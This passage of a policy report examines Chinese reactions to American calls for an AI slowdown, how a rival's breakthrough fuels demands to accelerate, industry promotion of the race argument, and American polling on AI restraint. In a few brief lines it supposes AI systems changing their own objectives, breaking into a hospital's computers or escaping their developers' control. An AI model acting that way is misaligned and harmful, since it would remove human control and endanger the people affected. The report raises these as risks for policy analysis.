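State outlets also reject the idea of a Sputnik moment. Shao's *Beyond the "Sputnik Moment" mindset* (2026), a column for the state news agency Xinhua, said that "there is no need to panic at another's progress". *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), published on the website of the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, argued that the phrase "justifies zero-sum bloc confrontation" and offered "DeepSeek Moment" as an alternative. Both articles fit the view of some researchers that the race story is mainly American. But both appeared in English and dealt with Western alarm at Chinese progress, which is easy for Chinese commentators to criticize. Neither discussed how China should react to an American surprise.

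China reacted more coldly to American talk of slowing down. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down and on the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit". Two days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to the debate by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Many people in China saw the proposal as an American attempt to stay ahead, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026).

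The essay gave some basis for that suspicion. Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, and wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A Chinese official who was seriously worried about losing control of AI could still refuse terms that kept China in second place.

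Other critics in state media thought the safety concerns were insincere. An analyst in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) called the proposal a way for the leading companies to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers. The newspaper noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans for a huge share sale, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted by Qi, predicted that "no company will actually slow down".

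Ma was at least partly wrong. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had also slowed its internal work. This did not win over the Chinese experts who met at a forum in Hong Kong two days later. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, as saying "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, head of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation.

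As an exception, Gao thought governments should restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own objectives. Many supporters of a halt fear such systems. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. If Xue is right, a government that waits for proof of danger before restricting a model may act too late.

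Chinese officials do accept some limits on AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay the same weekend as Amodei's, naming six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports that after the September summit Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes". Fear for the Party's survival might support Chinese restraint better than any American request.

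### Pressure without competitive elections

China has no opposition party to accuse Xi Jinping of losing the AI race and no independent legislature to hold hearings about it. But people within the system do benefit from faster AI development, and some of them have direct access to the leadership.

Chinese ministries compete for money and authority. An American advance helps those in charge of science and industry argue for new programmes, while the Cyberspace Administration and the security services can point to the dangers. The changes to the 2023 rules look like the result of this competition.

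Provincial and city leaders depend on the central government for promotion, so they try to show that they are delivering what it wants. From 2020, Beijing and several provinces wrote general AI into their programmes, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group. In August 2025 the State Council added related targets to its national AI plan. A halt would leave many local officials with half-used data centres and missed targets. Even without a surprise advance abroad, they would have reason to ask for exceptions or ignore violations by local companies.

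Chinese companies cannot openly campaign against the Party, but they can lobby in private, and successful ones gain access to leaders. DeepSeek's founder met the premier on the day R1 came out. Company engineers can also attack American companies fiercely in public. Forlini reported that Shengyu Liu of DeepSeek wrote a widely shared post comparing Anthropic achieving advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

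The military's role is harder to see. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Chinese officers and military researchers held seminars on what the match implied for command and war games, as the American analyst Elsa Kania described in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). The seminars show that the military was interested, but not whether generals pressed the leadership to go faster, since they would have done that in secret.

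Public opinion matters too, though the government shapes much of it. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Forlini that younger people were becoming more supportive of the government and that a narrative of "China rising, U.S. declining" was spreading. Chen thinks most Chinese people leave the risks of AI to the government and care more about its practical uses. Paul Triolo, another adviser, said that there was little public discussion of AI's threats to humanity, although Chinese safety researchers took the risk of losing control of AI seriously. These are two consultants' impressions, not survey results. If they are right, few ordinary people would defend a halt, and many would suspect that China had accepted it to please the Americans.

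China's decision to keep or end a halt in AI development would probably depend more on what a few dozen people at the top believe about the gap with the United States than on what the public believes. Censors could keep an American breakthrough out of the news, as they kept Ke Jie's defeat by AlphaGo off live broadcasts, and spare the leadership some of the outcry that Eisenhower faced after Sputnik. But they could not hide it from the ministries, companies and military officers who track American AI. Xi could then end the halt without a legislative vote, and might not announce the decision.

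## How does news of a rival's advance become a demand to accelerate?

In China, a few dozen people could decide that an American breakthrough justified ending a halt, but in the United States many more people would shape the response. First, experts and journalists explain what the evidence of a rival's advance means. Groups with a stake in the issue then present proposals they already held as the answer, opponents accuse the government of complacency, and leaders act to show resolve. These stages overlap. For example, David Sacks used Kimi K3 as an argument against regulation the day after its release, six days before the American and British governments published their tests of it.

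### Deciding what the evidence means

Most people can't judge a new AI model themselves, so they rely on other people's explanations, which can differ widely. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how American and Chinese officials and online commenters discussed DeepSeek in the months after it released R1. DeepSeek had trained its models on the H800, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet export controls on sales to China. American officials took this as evidence that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua cited it on its website as evidence that they had failed. Engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software, and Americans on Reddit mostly talked about Nvidia's share price.

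These are the main themes in each group, and individual posts surely varied. But people drew different conclusions from R1, depending a good deal on what they already wanted or feared.

### Why surprise matters more than capability

How much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind depends on how many times more likely it was to appear if the worrying possibility is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the original probability is expressed as odds, multiplied by that ratio, and converted back to a probability.

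Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a rival is close to dangerous AI. The rival then releases a new model. If a rival that is close would be four times as likely to release such a model as one that is not, the odds become 4 to 9, a chance of about 31 per cent. If it would be only 1.3 times as likely, the odds become 1.3 to 9, a chance of about 13 per cent.

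If everyone expected a rival to reach a certain level of capability by now, the release of a model at that level is not much evidence of anything, and informed people can reasonably stay calm. The same model would be stronger evidence if it came as a surprise. When Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek's V3 had cost about as much as the trend predicted, he was in effect saying that its release was weak evidence. People who had never heard of the trend were more surprised, and so had more reason to change their minds.

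The same arithmetic shows why gradual progress causes less alarm. Five releases in a row, each 1.3 times as likely when the rival is close as when it is not, would raise the chance that the rival is close from 10 to about 29 per cent, provided each was independent evidence. That is nearly the 31 per cent reached after the single big surprise, but no release would add more than about five percentage points. A correction should also count, so if later tests of the surprising model gave results that were half as likely when the rival is close as when it is not, the chance should fall from 31 to about 18 per cent.

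These figures are invented, and hardly anyone reasons this way about the news. The calculation also leaves out how a surprise damages the credibility of the people who failed to predict it. After Sputnik, the deputy defence secretary admitted that Soviet rocketry was better than Americans had believed. Anyone who heard that had less reason to trust the government's other estimates of Soviet strength.

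Even at a 31 per cent chance that the rival is close, it probably isn't. Whether that chance justifies dropping a restraint depends on what people think the rival would gain by getting there first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first country to build superintelligence could disarm all the others and lose little in doing so. AI would by then be doing the research that improves AI, so even a small lead would keep growing. People who believe this should already be alarmed at a 10 per cent chance, so a shock probably does less to change their minds than to get others to listen to them.

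### Proposals waiting for a problem

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon used 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government to try to explain why it suddenly takes up some ideas after ignoring them for years. By this account, the problems that worry officials, the proposals that specialists work on and the political mood develop more or less separately. A specialist may support a proposal for a decade before any problem makes it popular. When a crisis or an election brings these three together, a "policy window" opens, and the proposal's supporters have a short time to get it adopted. Kingdon also found that a crisis usually strengthens a worry officials already had, and rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself.

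This fits the earlier episodes well. The education act of 1958, von Braun's satellite and most of OpenAI's requests of March 2025 existed, at least in outline, before the events their supporters used to promote them. The window is short, which may also help explain why the Senate refused to block state AI laws in July 2025, five months after the panic over R1.

But a ready proposal and a suitable crisis do not always lead to a new policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts how, in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Trump's AI Action Plan did not include the idea, even though R1 had looked like a perfect opening for it. Supporters of restraint can also use a crisis to press their case, as the signatories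 of *Pacing the Frontier* did after the break-ins of July 2026.

Kingdon studied health and transport policy in the late 1970s, where officials had few secrets to keep and no foreign rival to fear. His theory is mainly about which ideas get serious attention, and much less about which become law. It is also easy to apply in hindsight, because any failed proposal can be explained by saying the window had closed. It can't be used to predict how big a shock it would take to undo a halt.

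### Accusations that leaders cannot answer

Once people have linked a proposal to a shock, they can accuse anyone who hesitates of complacency. Leaders fear this charge because if they hold back and the rival really is ahead, voters may remember them for losing the race. Overreacting usually hurts them less, because few people ever find out exactly what the rival could do. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and suffered little when it turned out not to exist.

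Leaders often have evidence that would help them but cannot show it, as when Eisenhower kept the U-2 photographs secret to protect the flights. Without that evidence, their reassurance is only a weak sign that the country is safe. A president would probably say it was safe whether or not it was, so the ratio in the calculation above is close to 1. Critics are freer to speak, and an alarming secret can leak, as the Gaither Report did.

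AI also makes reassurance harder because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count planes or missiles. Photographs could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed, but existing measures of AI capabilities are imprecise, and governments may well disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to make developers more secretive, which would leave the public with even less information.

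A model on public sale is an exception. American and British officials could test K3 and publish the results within a week, without revealing sources. But a government that had halted its own AI work might learn about a rival's secret training run from a single informant. If the informant reported that the run was failing, the government could not prove this to its critics without endangering the informant.

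### Acting to show resolve

Leaders who can't disprove an accusation of complacency can still do something visible. Eisenhower approved extra defence money that he thought was mostly needed to calm public opinion. National prestige matters as well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses work by Barnhart (2022) on prestige in the space race, which may have parallels in the US-China rivalry over AI. A leader concerned with prestige will probably prefer a huge data centre or a record-breaking model to better intelligence about the rival, even if the latter would be more useful.

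Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that, in a race for superintelligence, officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if the alternative was falling behind. Wang himself had told the United States to "race faster" after R1.

Still, a shock does not always force a leader to act, as Trump's mild first response to R1 showed.

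### Why emergency programmes outlast the emergency

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a "ratchet effect", in which government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to its earlier size. Several programmes from the Sputnik years followed this pattern. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union had only a small number of intercontinental missiles, but the United States still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles by 1967. ARPA soon lost most of its space work to NASA and the armed services, but it moved on to other research and still exists as DARPA. The student loans introduced in 1958 continued under a different name until 2017.

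Some of these programmes may have lasted because they were useful. But an emergency programme also creates employees, contractors and towns that depend on it and will lobby to keep it. Liu and Widder add that officials use claims about an AI race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof of the race. They describe a similar pattern with data centres. Investors paid for them because they believed that better AI needed ever more computing power, and the data centres then seemed to confirm that belief. R1 should have weakened it, but American officials responded by pressing for faster construction.

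Emergency measures without such support can disappear quickly. The licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chips lasted about three months. Nvidia lost money because of it, and no equally powerful company profited from it. If a government ended an AI halt, by contrast, developers, chip makers and electricity companies would profit within months. If the shock then proved to be a false alarm, restoring the halt would be much harder than keeping it would have been.

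### Threat inflation

Political scientists use the term "threat inflation" for presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. Chaim Kaufmann (2004) argued that the American government won support for invading Iraq in 2003 in large part because it controlled intelligence, so officials could publish what helped their case and withhold the rest. That explanation doesn't fit 1957, when the president played down the danger.

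Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) is a better match. Snyder argued that certain industries and armed services gain a great deal from an aggressive foreign policy, while the burden is spread thinly across everyone else. The groups that gain therefore campaign harder. They often know more about the supposed danger than the public does, and some of them come to believe their own propaganda.

Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance between what Snyder describes and the technology industry's lobbying about China. They think some people who talk of a race probably believe in it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating. AI companies know far more than anyone else about their own unreleased models, but they have less of an advantage with Chinese open-weight models, which outsiders can download and test themselves.

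Charges of threat inflation are hard to judge because it may take years to find out how large the threat really was. An honest mistake also looks much like an exaggeration. And governments sometimes underestimate threats. In September 1949 the CIA still thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier.

People on both sides of the AI debate can accuse their opponents of inflating a threat. Sacks accused his of exaggerating the threat from AI itself when he blamed the push for regulation on hysteria and on companies that wanted rules in their own favour.

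### How companies and investors promoted the race argument

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, gives the most detailed account of who has used the race argument since 2017 and what they wanted.

| Year | Who used the argument | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, to US intelligence officials | Billions of dollars in government funding for OpenAI |
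| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI; tighter export controls on chip-making equipment |
| 2024 | A website paid for by Andreessen's firm | Defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests of powerful models |
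| 2025 | The American Edge Project, funded by Meta | No separate AI laws in each state |
| 2025 | Nvidia | Looser export controls |

Sam Altman told officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One of them later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, said the open secret in Washington is "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

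Wang's company Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer reports that it ran in The Washington Post the day after the inauguration, while The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* places it in The Wall Street Journal on inauguration day. Either way, it appeared before most Americans had heard of R1. Scale already had nearly $250 million in Defense Department contracts.

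Company witnesses took similar positions in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. The head of one AI company warned senators against copying Chinese regulation, and an IBM executive asked them to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach that would rule out any limit on training. The race argument was also popular with senators of both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

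The industry then moved into elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm backed Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, which are groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", Fortune (2025) reported. WIRED found that a connected non-profit, Build American AI, was paying social media influencers. The campaign encouraged them to present China's progress as a danger to American jobs, privacy and security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, complained in its statement *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) that these advertisements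 were undisclosed and aimed partly at left-leaning audiences.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leaders to political groups before the 2026 elections. Not all of that money went to promoting the race argument, since the total includes money from Anthropic, which wants more regulation.

This evidence shows who promoted the argument and what they stood to gain. The evidence that the promotion worked is much weaker. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, but the main reason he gave was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), by October 2026 Leading the Future had gone a quarter without reporting a new donation, and groups favouring AI safety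 had become a major source of campaign money.

Profit was not the only motive for the promotion. Transformer links the 2022 export controls partly to officials and researchers worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, funded some of the institutions where such people worked. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

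### Did the race begin as a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, goes further than saying that companies exaggerated. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a US–China race for global dominance in AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He reasons that no country can race alone, and that China was not trying to win.

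Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke write in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, that most of the influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is near, and that the country's leaders have not made it a national goal. The government mainly wants businesses to use AI so that the economy depends less on cheap exports. The race to AGI is between American companies. Transformer's author, who has written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh and so is not an independent source, adds that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has also made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, as a state-led project would require.

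This claim is narrower than the word "fiction" suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that some rivalry over AI is inevitable for now, but they reject the idea that both countries are rushing towards one invention that would give the winner lasting control. Rendall and colleagues broadly agree, but warn that the story could come true if it leads China to believe that it has to race.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees, describing two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. There is also some evidence that Chinese ambitions have grown. In October 2025 NBC News reported that the Chinese technology company Alibaba had publicly embraced AGI and superintelligence as aims, according to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). One company's aims are not government policy, and Chinese developers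 have far less money than American ones, but Americans are no longer the only ones who talk about pursuing superintelligence.

More ordinary competition is real. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* describes countries trying to replace American technology, partly because of American export controls and trade disputes, and argues that China is well placed to benefit. A country can lose customers and influence this way without anyone building superintelligence.

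For a government considering a halt, the motives of China's leaders may matter less than what Chinese companies would do during it. Moonshot's models came close to the best American ones in 2026, even though nobody has shown that China had a state project to reach superintelligence first. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies could overtake them just by trying to sell better products. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument matters more for whether China would agree to a joint halt, because a government that isn't set on winning would give up less by agreeing.

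A speaker's interest in the race argument, financial or otherwise, is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Von Braun badly wanted permission to launch a satellite in 1957, and he was right that the Army could do it quickly, although it took longer than the sixty days he promised.

Comparing a speaker's advice before and after the evidence changes can show whether the advice depends on it. Sacks estimated the American lead at three to six months in January 2025 and, according to Fox Business, at six to nine months in June 2026. He wanted fewer rules both times, so his advice probably did not depend much on the size of the lead.

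## Do voters want to drop restraint when a rival moves ahead?

Most Americans tell pollsters that their country should lead the world in AI. Most also want stricter rules for AI, even if they slow development or put the lead at risk. Very few surveys have asked whether people would still want restraint if another country moved ahead. In two that did, support for restraint fell by 16 percentage points. That was enough to turn opinion in favour of building AI weapons, but not in favour of developing AI in general as fast as possible.

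### Americans want both the lead and the rules

In March and April 2025, about two months after DeepSeek released R1, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI. According to *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37 per cent chose 10 and 72 per cent chose 6 or higher. The answers were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China led instead. RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House that the country must win at AI.

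That conclusion is too strong, because a 6 is only just above the middle of the scale. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, in which respondents chose from worded answers instead of a numerical scale. American leadership was extremely or very important to 43 per cent of them, somewhat important to 34 per cent, and not too important or not at all important to 22 per cent. RAND's results were similar, with about 45 per cent of respondents choosing 9 or 10. A little under half of Americans seem to care a great deal about leading, and most of the others care somewhat.

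More respondents to a RAND survey gave the top score to oversight than to American leadership. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 48 per cent gave a 10 to the importance of having a responsible body monitor the most capable AI systems for safety. When asked whom they would trust most to manage such systems, the largest group answered "none of the above", but more than half of those who did pick someone chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership leaned towards the American government or private firms, so a shock that increased this worry might make international control less popular.

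Gallup came closer than RAND to asking people to choose between leadership and oversight, in a survey of 3,128 adults from 25 April to 5 May 2025. It ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Yet 79 per cent also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59 per cent must have held both views.

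Gallup's question made restraint easy to choose because it combined AI safety with data security, which hardly anyone opposes, and the downside it gave was slower development, which doesn't necessarily mean falling behind. Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats, asked more directly about falling behind. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes its survey of 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead in AI as a result. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

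A year earlier, from 23 to 28 March 2025, the firm had asked 2,299 voters about rules that might make American companies less competitive. A majority chose the rules then too, and a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down. Both surveys described only a possible loss, and voters may answer differently if they hear that China has already taken the lead.

### Many already think China is ahead

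Pew also asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. Thirty-six per cent said China, 12 per cent said the United States, 18 per cent said the two were about equal, and 33 per cent were not sure. Pew asked this about three weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Gallup had found a similar mood in 2025, when 22 per cent said the United States was falling behind other countries and 12 per cent said it was moving ahead.

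People held this belief before DeepSeek. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes a survey in which some people rated American AI research and others rated China's. Fifty-two per cent of those asked about China's research thought it was above average or the best in the world, while 46 per cent of those asked about American research said the same. By most measures, the United States was well ahead at the time.

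News that China has caught up would therefore not greatly surprise the third of Americans who already think it is ahead. It would be a bigger surprise to investors, officials and technology executives, who track the American lead closely and have more to lose.

The groups most likely to think China is ahead are also less interested in leading. Among Democrats and people who lean towards the party, 43 per cent told Pew that China was more advanced, compared with 30 per cent on the Republican side. In the Democratic group, 34 per cent called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 54 per cent of the Republican group. Women were also more likely than men to think China was ahead and less likely to care strongly about leading. These group averages can't show how individuals combine the two opinions. Still, if believing that a rival leads were enough to make people want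 a race, one would expect the opposite pattern.

### What changes when the rival moves first

In a 2025 survey, Gallup asked whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons, which use AI to select and attack targets without a person deciding each time, and whether it should do so if other countries developed them first. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that opinion reversed in the second case. Strong support rose by 13 points to 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

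America's New Majority Project, a polling project linked to the former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked a similar question about AI in general. It asked whether people preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or ones that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. It then had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader and asked again. The summary gives no date or sample size, but it probably comes from around 2023.

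| Poll | Position | Before considering the rival | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Support developing autonomous weapons | 39% | 53% |
| Vigers and Lall | Oppose developing them | 48% | 32% |
| America's New Majority Project | Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| America's New Majority Project | Limit rapid development | 66% | 50% |

In both polls, support for going ahead rose by 14 points and support for holding back fell by 16. Opinion on weapons reversed because it had been fairly evenly divided. The limits on AI had started with a lead of 47 points, so they kept a lead of 17. The exact match between the shifts must be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that the initial level of support for a restraint matters a great deal.

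Neither poll is a proper experiment. Gallup's article mentions no random assignment, and America's New Majority Project asked the same people the same question twice. People who hear a question again right after a warning may guess that the pollster expects a different answer. But one sentence in a questionnaire is much weaker than a week of frightening headlines, so a real breakthrough might change far more minds at first. Some might change back within a few months.

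Randomized experiments support the finding on weapons. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, news that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for American ones, and so did the same news about allies. Americans don't need new weapons against allies, so people may partly be concluding that such weapons are now normal or inevitable. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had found years earlier that opposition to these weapons weakened when people learned that adversaries were building them. "All of a sudden those morals qualms go away," he told students, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* in The Colgate Maroon-News.

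The identity of the enemy seems to matter less. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Telling people that the opponent was a terrorist group rather than an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons than the others.

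### Warnings about China in general

A broader warning about China can also make Americans more hawkish. In September 2023 researchers randomly assigned 3,335 Democrats and Republicans to read a warning about China or nothing. The warning covered China's military build-up, theft of technology and subsidies for its own companies. Different versions attributed it to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or non-partisan experts. All the versions raised support for tougher policies, such as higher military spending and less trade and scientific exchange with China. The effect was similar in both parties, whichever source the warning named.

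These results suggest that a Chinese breakthrough could produce an unusually united demand for action. But the researchers did not ask about AI rules, and most of the policies they asked about were aimed at China. Similarly, after R1 and K3, politicians of both parties readily agreed on restricting Chinese products, while weakening rules at home remained controversial.

In 2019, GovAI published an early experiment testing messages about an AI race. All participants first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a security official's argument for heavy investment to stay ahead. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to catastrophic war, or a similar warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking that appealed to the good of all humanity. A comparison group read no argument.

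Afterwards everyone said how much they agreed with two proposals. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and the other was to cooperate with China even if the United States gave up some advantages. The official's argument had very little effect on the answers. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing support for military investment.

Talk of a race may still influence people. The comparison group had also read that a race was beginning, so the experiment could not measure the effect of that news. A more lasting finding is that people's answers on the two proposals were almost unrelated, with a correlation of -0.05. People who supported military investment were hardly any less likely to support cooperation.

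### Why weapons and safety rules differ

Many people want a weapon mainly because an enemy has one or may soon get it, so the main reason for restraint largely disappears when the enemy moves first. Rules for civilian AI, however, also protect people from their own country's products. If an American system might break into a hospital's computers or escape its developer's control, a better Chinese model does not reduce that danger.

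A halt would combine features of both, because it would cover chatbots and medical software as well as systems with obvious military uses. After a shock, it would probably keep more public support if people still saw frontier AI as something that could go wrong at home than if they came to see it as a weapon that only China now had.

People may also support a ban on weapons that they would want to build if no ban existed. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults and gave them the best arguments from each side before asking their opinion. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that 74 per cent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with a UN agency to enforce it. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally in favour. The survey ran from 30 July to 7 August, three months after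 Gallup found that a majority favoured building such weapons if other countries did so first.

These answers are consistent because a person can want no country to have autonomous weapons and still refuse to let their own be the only one without them. *AI on the Battlefield?* supports this explanation, since competition from other countries increased support for American weapons without changing support for global limits.

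That is encouraging for a joint halt, as long as people believe the other side is keeping to it. America's New Majority Project found that 74 per cent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, including 66 per cent of Democrats. If China produced a breakthrough during a halt, most Americans would probably suspect cheating before anyone had evidence. Inspectors who could quickly show where the new system came from would then matter as much to public support as to enforcement.

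The Maryland survey also tested whether arguments against regulation would change people's minds about domestic rules. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that rules could harm innovation, but most still favoured all five domestic proposals. For instance, 79 per cent wanted a government test for any new AI program that would make important decisions about people's lives, such as in healthcare or banking.

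Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. The researchers showed people possible sets of AI rules with varying features. On average, people favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones. However, the average combines very different countries, and the features did not include the rival's behaviour.

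### How wording changes support for a halt

The share of Americans who would stop AI development ranges from about an eighth to nearly two-thirds, depending on the question. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is close to a halt. Support for the ban depended heavily on the alternative. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters clearly preferred the ban to no regulation, but just as clearly preferred compulsory safety standards to the ban.

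The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI work, asked only about a pause and found wide support. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the wording of two more polls, from September 2026, in which people could choose between stopping and slowing down.

| Pollster and date | What people could choose | Share for stopping | Reported by |
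|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Whether to support an immediate pause until AI is proved safe | Just under two-thirds | Future of Life Institute |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% (17% for no regulation) | AI Policy Institute |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | The same ban, or compulsory safety standards | 21% (66% for standards) | AI Policy Institute |
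| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September 2026 | Stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster | 30% (47% for slowing down) | Hendrix |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | Stop, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up | 12% (43% for slowing down) | Hendrix |

Quinnipiac and CBS polled a week apart, and Quinnipiac found more than twice as much support for stopping. Its question gave a reason to stop and implied that the stop would end once someone had checked the systems, while the CBS question did neither. The polls also used different samples, but that alone is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap. A government announcing a halt would probably get more support if it clearly stated the conditions for resuming work.

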